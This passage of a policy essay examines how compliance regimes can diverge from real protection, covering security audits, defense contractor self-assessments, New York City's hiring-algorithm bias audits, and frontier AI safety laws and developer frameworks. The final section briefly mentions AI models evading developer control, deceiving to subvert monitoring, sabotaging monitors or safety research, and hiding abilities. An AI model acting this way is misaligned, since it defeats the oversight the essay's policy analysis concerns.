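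On the other hand, the experts may have been too lenient toward standards their jobs depended on. The two who assessed the tax standard worked for New York City's cybersecurity agency, and they rejected two of the problems because the city already did more than the standard required. For example, it always encrypted whole tax records. That protected the city's taxpayers, but an agency that did only what the standard required would still have the problem.

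Another difficulty is that audits happen on known dates. New York's compliance team spent about four months preparing for a single IRS inspection. A PCI DSS assessor told the researchers that organizations often put off repairs, then assign one or two employees to finish them in the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. Auditors certified the retailer Target as compliant with PCI DSS in September 2013, and it suffered a large breach that November. The timing alone does not show whether Target met every requirement and was still vulnerable, or whether the auditors missed something.

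Heavy fines can also make organizations reluctant to look for weaknesses. NERC can impose fines of up to $1 million a day, and it fines companies even for violations they report themselves. The power grid expert thought this encouraged companies to do the minimum, since extra precautions might uncover a violation. He proposed dropping fines for self-reported violations, which would remove that deterrent but might also let a company neglect its duties and escape a fine by reporting the violation later. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies that disclosed weak controls before a restatement also gained no visible protection from doing so.

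### Hospitals that installed more technology

Angst and colleagues asked why hospitals kept having breaches even as they spent more on security. They suspected that some hospitals adopted security technology substantively, by building it into daily work, and others symbolically, to look responsible. They counted how many technologies each hospital had from a list of about ten, including firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners, and matched the counts with publicly reported breaches.

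Nobody had recorded how seriously each hospital used its technology, so the researchers had to infer it. They assumed that the hospitals fell into hidden groups and used a statistical method called a growth mixture model to estimate which group each hospital probably belonged to, based on its breaches over time. They chose two groups because their theory distinguished two kinds of adoption. The likelihood of a breach rose steeply over the nine years in one group, which they identified as the symbolic adopters, and was roughly flat after the first year in the other.

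They then tested which characteristics predicted a hospital's group. Hospitals were more likely to be in the symbolic group if they were small, old, for-profit or religious, belonged to a small hospital system, or had adopted few innovative technologies. Teaching hospitals were more likely to be in the substantive group, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

In the symbolic group, the odds of a breach grew about 6 percent faster per year with each additional security technology. The researchers had expected more technology to reduce breaches in the substantive group, but it had no significant effect on the trend there.

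The model formed the "symbolic" and "substantive" groups from the hospitals' breach records, so it is partly circular to say that symbolic adoption led to more breaches. Six of the seven predictions about the hospitals' characteristics were right, which gives the labels some independent support. But small, old hospitals may also have less money and fewer security specialists, so the symbolic group could include hospitals that tried hard but lacked the means.

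The researchers also counted each breach reported by a hospital system against every hospital in that system. For 2005 to 2010, this gave them 515 hospitals with a breach, while an earlier study using the same databases had found 234. System size was one of the characteristics that distinguished the groups, so a different way of counting might have changed the results.

More technology could be associated with more breaches because it helps hospitals notice them or, as Angst and colleagues suggest, because publicity about advanced security attracts hackers. They also considered whether breaches were prompting hospitals to buy technology, but changing the time lags in the analysis made little difference. At the least, the study is a reason not to treat a list of installed products as a measure of security.

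### Defense contractors that assess themselves

American defense contractors hold sensitive information such as engineering drawings. A standard contract clause requires them to provide "adequate security" for it, which generally includes meeting the requirements of NIST SP 800-171, as Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* explains. For years, the Defense Department relied mainly on contractors to assess themselves. Scores range from 110 for a contractor that meets all 110 requirements to −203 for one that meets none, because the more important requirements carry more points.

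In 2019, the department's inspector general reported that contractors did not consistently implement required controls, including basic ones such as strong passwords. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, assessed its own compliance and reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. The company did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

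The Justice Department brought that case under the False Claims Act, which penalizes anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so a contractor cannot protect itself by refusing to check whether its claims are true. Whistleblowers can also sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

In November 2026, two related contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle False Claims Act allegations. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that between 2018 and 2024 they lacked required security plans for long periods, failed to implement all the required controls and submitted inaccurate assessments. The government did not cite any breach, and no court ruled on whether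 the allegations were true.

These False Claims Act cases avoid the problem of measuring security. Prosecutors have to show that the contractor knowingly misstated what it had done to get paid, not that it was likely to suffer a breach. This makes the Act a good tool against policy-practice decoupling, and it gives contractors a reason to report low scores honestly. The Act can do little about a contractor that truthfully reports meeting all 110 requirements and is still insecure. Cases can also take years, and the government usually needs a whistleblower or another lead to find them.

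### The pause in outside certification

The Defense Department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check contractors' security before awarding contracts, and revised it in 2021. The revised program has three levels. At Level 1, contractors with only basic contract information assess themselves. At Level 2, which covers more sensitive information, some contractors may assess themselves and others need a certificate from an accredited private assessor. At Level 3, which covers certain highly sensitive information, the department assesses contractors itself.

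Self-assessments under CMMC began in November 2025, and the requirement for outside certificates was due to expand a year later. But MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* reports that the department suspended that second phase on July 13, 2026. The department cited prohibitive costs and said CMMC was driving innovative companies out of defense work. On September 3, it told contracting officers to remove third-party assessment requirements from existing contracts and active solicitations. Contractors must still protect the information and assess themselves, and the government still carries out some assessments.

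The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended the review by saying that "compliance doesn't equal security" (quoted in MeriTalk, *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*). She added that an assessment is a check at one point in time, and that CMMC did not address how to make a manufacturing line resilient. Stevens and colleagues' findings support her general point. But removing the outside assessor does not improve inadequate controls, and it makes false or mistaken self-assessments harder to catch, the problem CMMC was meant to solve.

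The department's stronger argument is cost. It cited Small Business Administration estimates that each certification costs a small business $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 if it can assess itself. If the two groups of businesses are otherwise similar, about two thirds of the cost would remain without the outside assessor. Much of the burden may therefore come from the security requirements and the preparation, which the suspension leaves in place.

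Small contractors told Congress in November 2026 that part of the problem was that agencies labeled information inconsistently. As a result, contractors sometimes secured a whole package of data when only a small part needed protection, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. One five-person company had received a quote of nearly $200,000 for preparation for an outside assessment, the assessor's fee and any necessary repairs. Clearer labels could reduce such costs without lowering the standard for information that needs protection.

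A task force had outlined several short- and medium-term changes to the program by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the second phase was still on hold as of the November hearing.

Some contractors may seek certificates anyway. In a survey described in MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, 78.2 percent of respondents already had a Level 2 certificate from an outside assessor or were working toward one. Prime contractors can require certificates from their subcontractors even when the government does not, and only 23.3 percent of the primes surveyed said they were relaxing their own requirements. Redspin, which ran the survey, employs CMMC assessors and has an interest in the program's survival, and contractors that care about certification may have been more likely to respond.

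### Whether public statements about security can be enforced

Companies also describe their security to customers and investors, and the SEC has tried to hold one to its description. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in software updates from SolarWinds, an American company whose customers included federal agencies. In October 2023, the SEC sued the company and its head of information security, Timothy Brown. In a security statement on its website, SolarWinds had claimed to have strong password practices and careful limits on employees' access to its systems. The SEC alleged that employees knew neither claim was true.

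In July 2024, a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case. He rejected the SEC's attempt to treat poor cybersecurity as a failure of internal accounting controls, because he read the law as covering financial accounting. He also dismissed claims about general boasts in press releases and blog posts, because the boasts were too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. But he let the fraud claims based on the security statement continue, because its descriptions of passwords and access were specific enough to be false.

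The SEC dropped what remained of the case in November 2025 and cannot bring it again, though it said the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. No court therefore decided whether the security statement was fraudulent, and the 2024 ruling, by a single trial judge, does not bind other courts. The ruling still suggests that a company takes less legal risk by promising "strong security" than by describing its password rules. A company's lawyers might reasonably respond by making its public statements vaguer, which would leave customers with less to check.

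### Evidence that security measures work

Security controls can still help. Angst and colleagues acknowledge earlier studies of hospitals and other organizations that linked more security resources to fewer incidents. They also stress that organizations still need basic technologies such as firewalls to repel constant, simple attacks. A control that stops most of those attacks can still fail against a skilled intruder.

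The British government says organizations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. The scheme covers five basic areas, including software updates, firewalls and account access. Insurance claims are a more useful measure than an auditor's opinion because they record losses that someone asked an insurer to cover.

Careful organizations are more likely to seek a certificate, so certified firms can make fewer claims even if the certificate prevents nothing. Suppose that careful firms make a claim in 1 percent of years and careless firms in 6 percent, whether or not they are certified. If 80 percent of certified firms are careful but only 20 percent of uncertified firms are, certified firms will make claims in 2 percent of years and uncertified firms in 5 percent. Certified firms would then make 60 percent fewer claims.

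A gap of 92 percent would require a far more extreme difference between the two groups, so some of the British figure probably reflects real protection. But certified firms may also differ in size, industry or insurance coverage. A better test would assign help with certification at random and compare later losses, though it would need many firms because serious incidents are rare.

Organizations can also go beyond what the rules require. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes organizations in sectors such as electricity, healthcare and finance that added their own security measures to fill actual or perceived gaps in mandatory programs. New York City's cybersecurity agency had two such measures, a board that reviewed every request to change its systems and an automatic alert whenever someone connected a new device. The tax standard required neither, so an auditor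 who used only its checklist would have given the city no credit for them.

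## New York City's audit law for hiring algorithms

A large employer accepts and rejects many applicants, and anyone with its records can count them, whereas breaches are too rare at any one organization to measure its security. New York City's Local Law 144 relies on such counts of hiring decisions. It forbids employers to use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has calculated, within the past year, how often the software selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer has published the results. The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms.

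### Which employers and tools the law covers

The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" for a job at an office in the city, or for a remote job associated with such an office. These tools use machine learning or similar techniques to score, rank or classify people. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the law can cover a tool that only screens résumés at an early stage, but not one that the employer uses to look for people who have not applied.

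The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), this happens only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, such as a manager's opinion

At least 10 business days before using the tool, the employer must tell applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

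### How an auditor computes the impact ratio

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

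The auditor calculates these figures for men and women, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The employer must post the ratios on the employment section of its website, along with the selection or scoring rates, the number of applicants, the source of the data and the date of the audit.

Federal guidelines on discrimination treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign that a neutral-looking practice may have a disparate impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 does not adopt it or set any other minimum. DCWP tells employers that the law requires no specific action in response to the results, though other discrimination laws still apply. An example in DCWP's rule describes a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" and gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. Under Local Law 144, an employer with that result could keep using the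 tool once it had published the figures and given notice.

### What students found on 391 employers' websites

Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers and their profiles on LinkedIn and Indeed, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed, which yielded two more audits.

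Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no visible audit might not use hiring software, or might have decided that the law does not cover its software. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have an audit and be withholding it, or have posted it somewhere hard to find. A notice that seems to be missing may have gone to applicants by mail or email. Some of these explanations involve a violation and others do not, and an outsider cannot tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", a state in which missing evidence of compliance cannot count as evidence of a violation, because nobody outside the firm knows whether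 the law applies to it.

The compliance rate could therefore be very high or very low. If the 18 employers that posted audits all used tools the law covers, and only 20 of the 391 employers used such tools, then 90 percent of covered employers posted their audits. If 200 employers used such tools, only 9 percent did. An auditor with the right records can compute an impact ratio in minutes, but the public has no list of the employers required to publish one.

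Of the 26 employers that completed a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study covers mainly employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices sent only to applicants because they did not submit applications. But published audits were still scarce a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they knew to be public in early November 2024, sixteen months after enforcement began, and found 44 reports covering 116 audits.

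### How an employer can put itself outside the law

Whether the law covers a tool depends partly on how much weight the employer gives its output, and the employer decides that in private. Suppose a company ranks applicants by a formula that gives 40 percent of the weight to a software score, 35 percent to an interview and 25 percent to a work sample. The software score has the most weight, so the company needs an audit. If the company changes the weights to 38, 38 and 24 percent, it would probably hire almost the same people, but the score would no longer outweigh every other criterion. The company could then stop auditing the tool, provided it does not use the score to overrule other factors.

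This kind of avoidance is legal. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that employers can properly say the law does not cover them as long as human managers play the predominant role in the decision.

A company's description of its process may also be wrong. Its policy may tell recruiters to consider each application as a whole, while a recruiter with 800 résumés opens only the 50 that the software ranks highest. The software alone has then rejected the other 750 applicants. This is policy-practice decoupling, and it is unusually hard to detect here because a company that believes the law does not apply to it publishes nothing for an outsider to check.

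The students found some doubtful interpretations of the law. Several employers told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that alone does not exempt an employer from the audit requirement. Another employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

Wright and colleagues recommend covering any system that produces a simplified score or ranking of applicants, however the employer claims to use it. A regulator could then decide whether the law applies by looking at the product. But an employer that barely glances at the score would have to pay for an audit, and employers would lose a reason to rely less on software. The present rule may already lead some employers to rely less on it. One told the researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. That choice made hiring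 fairer only if the human recruiters were less biased than the software.

### Why the published ratios look good

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.80. At face value, this suggests that hiring software in New York rarely has a disparate impact.

However, Wright and colleagues report that auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, have ratios below 0.80. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the audit. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that removed an audit with ratios below 0.80 in two categories, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

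An employer with a poor ratio has good reason to hide it, because publishing it could help someone sue for discrimination. The maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $547,500 a year, but a federal case can cost far more. The auditors' recollections cannot show what share of audits employers withhold, but they are enough to show that the posted ratios are a poor guide to the unpublished ones.

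The legal risk of publishing an audit has changed since the study. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. In December 2025, New York State added disparate impact to its human rights law, which may lead to more claims under state law, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Employers in the city therefore still have a reason not to publish unfavorable audits.

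### What a good ratio leaves out

Even if every employer published accurate ratios, readers would learn little about whether hiring was fair. A tool that picked people at random would have a ratio close to 1.00 for every large group, even though it ignored who could do the job. A low ratio may reflect a real difference in qualifications among the applicants, which is why federal guidelines treat it as a reason to investigate. The required calculations also leave out age and disability. In 2023, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled a case over software that automatically rejected older applicants, and such software could have excellent ratios in a Local Law 144 audit.

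Employers that use the same tool can rely on one audit if each contributes its data, but combining the data can hide discrimination. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one company, and 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women at another. Each company has an impact ratio of 0.50 for the group selected less often. In the combined data, the tool selects 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, so both companies can publish a ratio of 1.00.

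Auditors may also omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This is statistically sound, because a single selection can change a small group's ratio substantially. In another of DCWP's worked examples, a résumé-screening tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. But this is the only ratio below 0.80 in the example, and an auditor could omit it because the 17 women are less than 1 percent of the 2,571 applicants. The employer must still publish the group's size and selection rate, so a determined reader could calculate the ratio. In the audits that Wright and colleagues examined, employers had omitted 20 percent of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups.

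Auditors also have considerable discretion. DCWP does not approve auditors, and it allows an audit to limit its data to a certain period or region if the audit explains why. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules largely let auditors decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues report that even some auditors who have done this work argue that the audits are not a full evaluation of a hiring tool.

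### How the city checked compliance

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had checked the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

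Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. DCWP had taken the 32 companies from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with published audits. DCWP therefore appears to have missed problems in public documents, at companies that had at least partly complied. It had made little use of its own enforcement workbook or of the experts in the city's technology office. It seems to have deferred to many of the posted audits, much as judges deferred to employers' grievance procedures.

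DCWP otherwise waited for complaints, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 telephone line, 75 percent of their calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

Better call routing would fix only part of this problem. DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but an applicant who received no notice usually does not know that the employer used one. An employer that ignores the law completely is therefore less likely to attract a complaint than one that posts a flawed audit.

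DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak because DCWP had few ways to find such evidence. DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to track complaints properly and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report, however, that the Comptroller found that the law allows such enforcement and that DCWP rarely attempted it.

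### Changes since the Comptroller's audit

DCWP now has more capacity to look for violations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It also describes a plan to add 71 positions to a staff of 450. In September 2026, Levine announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that on October 1, DCWP and two other city agencies warned that companies cannot blame an algorithm to escape responsibility for breaking the law.

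The new staff could do the technical reviews that the Comptroller found lacking. But WilmerHale's account of Levine's first ten months, published in late November, lists Local Law 144 among the laws DCWP enforces and describes no case under it. More staff also would not change the law's test for which tools it covers. Fisher Phillips describes state bills that would close this coverage gap and let applicants sue employers, software developers and vendors.

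Illinois and Connecticut have chosen different duties. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using artificial intelligence in employment decisions if the effect is discriminatory, whether or not anyone has audited the tool (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires employers to disclose their use of such tools but does not require bias audits. It also allows evidence of anti-bias testing to count in discrimination claims. That gives employers a reason to test their tools, but if judges do not examine the tests closely, a weak test could protect an employer as much as a good one.

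## Frontier AI safety laws and the developers' own frameworks

Local Law 144 specifies which number auditors must calculate, but there is no agreed measure of the danger that an AI model will act against the wishes of the people who built it or use it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have nevertheless passed laws that address this danger in the most capable models, known as frontier models. These laws rely heavily on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they will assess and reduce the risks of their own models.

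### What the four laws require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". In a press release quoted by ASIS International, the European Commission says these companies must "assess and mitigate" such risks, including "risks related to loss of control over the model". A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Recitals help courts interpret the Act but create no duties.

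A Code of Practice gives the details, and companies may sign it to show that they comply. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, says signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company estimates the likelihood and severity of each risk and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process until it is. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says companies decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. They then record their work in a Framework and a Model Report, which resemble documents that AI companies already produced. Under the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), assessment and mitigation should be proportionate to the risks.

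That chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, according to their statement on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. A regulator can get to know so few companies well, which New York City's agency could never do with the city's employers. But each company's habits also have more influence on what counts as normal practice.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The incident must also involve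 one of three things, such as a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, and the risk that a model circumvents oversight while the developer uses it internally. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about "critical safety incidents" within 15 days.

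Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception counts only if a model uses it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, does so outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, and does so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model breaks out of its restrictions and does $5 million of damage to someone's computers, the event may therefore fall outside the definition.

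New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it that December but objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. Her objection led to amendments, signed in March 2026, that brought the act into line with California's law. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original article with sections on transparency, reporting and disclosure, so the duty she considered vague gives way to one whose content each developer supplies.

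The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* shows that New York uses California's narrow definition of a loss-of-control incident. But New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and the state's penalties are higher than California's. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

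Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois' SB 315 as the third state law built on the same template. The governor signed the bill in July 2026. Parts take effect in January 2027, but developers do not need a framework or an audit until 2028.

| Duty | Where it applies | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks and reduce them to a level the company has defined as acceptable | EU | Process, with an outcome the company defines |
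| Write, carry out and follow a safety framework | California, New York from 2027, Illinois from 2028 | Process |
| Publish the framework and a report on each new model | The three states | Disclosure |
| Report serious incidents to the authorities | EU and the three states | Disclosure |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | The three states | Disclosure |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Illinois from 2028 | Audit |

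None of the four laws sets its own maximum level of risk or states how well aligned a model must be before its developer releases it.

### What an Illinois auditor will check

The law firm Akerman points out that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. The Illinois audit is meant to provide one. Under the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority.

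Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists protections for the auditor's independence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do under Sarbanes-Oxley. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may remove trade secrets and security information from the copy that the public and the state receive.

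Suppose a framework promises to test whether a model will sabotage attempts to monitor it. An auditor could discover that employees skipped the test, or that executives overruled the person who was supposed to act on the result. Such findings would narrow the gap between policy and practice, but the law does not require the auditor to find out whether the test can detect a model that would do this kind of sabotage.

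### How a company comes to write its own legal standard

In SB 53's findings, California's legislature says that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an "industry best practice". Researchers usually have to trace Edelman's legal endogeneity through court opinions, but here the legislature openly adopted the industry's structure. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, and California made frameworks compulsory only two years later.

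Suppose one developer promises in its framework to stop training a model if it sabotages its monitors in more than 1 percent of tests. A second developer promises that its executives will consider the results of sabotage tests. Both find a rate of 3 percent and continue training. Only the first has broken the law, although the two models are equally dangerous. Its lawyers have a good reason to recommend vaguer language, much as the SolarWinds ruling gave companies a reason to avoid describing their security in detail.

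California's penalties add to this problem. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. If delaying a model would cost $50 million, a developer would save money by breaking its framework unless the state could prove dozens of violations or the damage to its reputation was severe. The EU has more leverage because it can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

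There is still a reasonable case for this design. Coglianese and Lazer's argument for management-based regulation fits frontier AI closely, because governments can neither measure the outcome nor name a method that reliably produces it. A legislature that wrote a detailed alignment test into law today might require something useless. SB 53 also makes developers' once-voluntary promises enforceable and forbids developers to mislead the public about keeping them.

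Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, go further and argue that some legal uncertainty is necessary. In their account of the AI Act, lawmakers set broad duties, standards bodies and regulators turn these into specifications, and engineers turn the specifications into tests. What the engineers learn can then change the standards or the law. Settling the meaning of the duties too early would stop that learning.

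Edelman describes much the same process, but less optimistically. Its results depend on who takes part. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues envision regulators, independent experts and civil society working out what the law means together, sometimes in "sandboxes" where developers test systems under a regulator's supervision. By contrast, SB 53 lets a developer write its framework without negotiating with anyone.

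### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

A developer can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version centers on two kinds of document, Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

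SB 53 allows a developer to weaken its own framework. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but no official has to approve either. Anthropic's reasoning for weakening its pledge has some merit, because a careful company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the weakened pledge would protect the public least when several companies are close to building a dangerous model, because competition is strongest then.

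The law may even have made the old pledge less attractive, since retaining it would have exposed Anthropic to penalties. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when the new version took effect. The timing is only weak evidence for this explanation, because competition alone would account for the change.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first prominent allegation that a developer had violated SB 53, made by The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it classified as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework called for special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said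 OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this model lacked it. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. It also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on tests it considered reasonable proxies and on the judgment of its own experts, including an internal Safety Advisory Group.

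OpenAI therefore wrote the rule, interpreted it, chose the tests for whether it applied, and judged the results. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disputed that the wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release.

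None of this proves a violation. OpenAI may have meant to require the safeguards only for autonomous models, and its tests may have been right about this model. But a court could examine the question more closely than the participants in the public exchange did. SB 53 has an exception for false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but none for failing to follow a framework. A judge could also ask whether the clarification was really a material change, because OpenAI would then have had to publish and justify it as one. If the judge instead accepted OpenAI's reading because the company had completed its internal review, that would be the kind of deference Krieger and colleagues found in discrimination cases.

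Nolan also quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, who called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The California Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

### New roles and documents inside technology companies

These disputes show what companies publish, but not what happens to the employees who do the work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published from 2019 to August 2025. "Responsible AI" here covers fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and related aims.

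Much of the formal structure changed. Early studies found that individual enthusiasts did most of the work, often without training or dedicated time. Some developers discovered biases by accident. Later studies describe specialized jobs, steering committees, mandatory checklists and internal audits. Documentation became part of some employees' performance targets. Practitioners who had never heard of fairness-testing software in the early studies were using it routinely in the later ones.

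The organizations' priorities changed much less. More than 120 of the 161 studies, from the earliest to the most recent, report that companies gave this work lower priority than building and releasing products. Practitioners described understaffed teams and evaluations that were superficial because they had to fit a product team's deadline. A similar number of studies found that even the people responsible for this work often lacked the necessary expertise. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric their software offered without understanding what the metrics meant, then picked some and used them to justify the model.

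More than 100 studies found the available guidelines and tools too general to guide daily engineering decisions. Practitioners in several studies feared that their own procedures were turning into box-checking. Deng and colleagues, citing Edelman and Waldman, suggest that symbolic compliance may already be emerging in this field.

Studies of this kind are better at detecting new structures than at measuring their effects. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, and only two included controlled experiments. An employee can reliably report that a company has set up a committee, but may not know whether it made the products safer. The early and late studies also mostly questioned different people. In one of the better comparisons, 26 practitioners first questioned in 2020 were questioned again in 2023, and they reported a broad shift toward taking AI ethics seriously. Five of the review's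 nine authors work at Microsoft, so they have useful knowledge of the industry but also ties to it.

The results may not apply fully to frontier developers. Deng and colleagues say research on generative AI is still scarce and call for studies of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in particular. Those companies have more money than the startups in the review, but they may have even stronger reasons to hurry.

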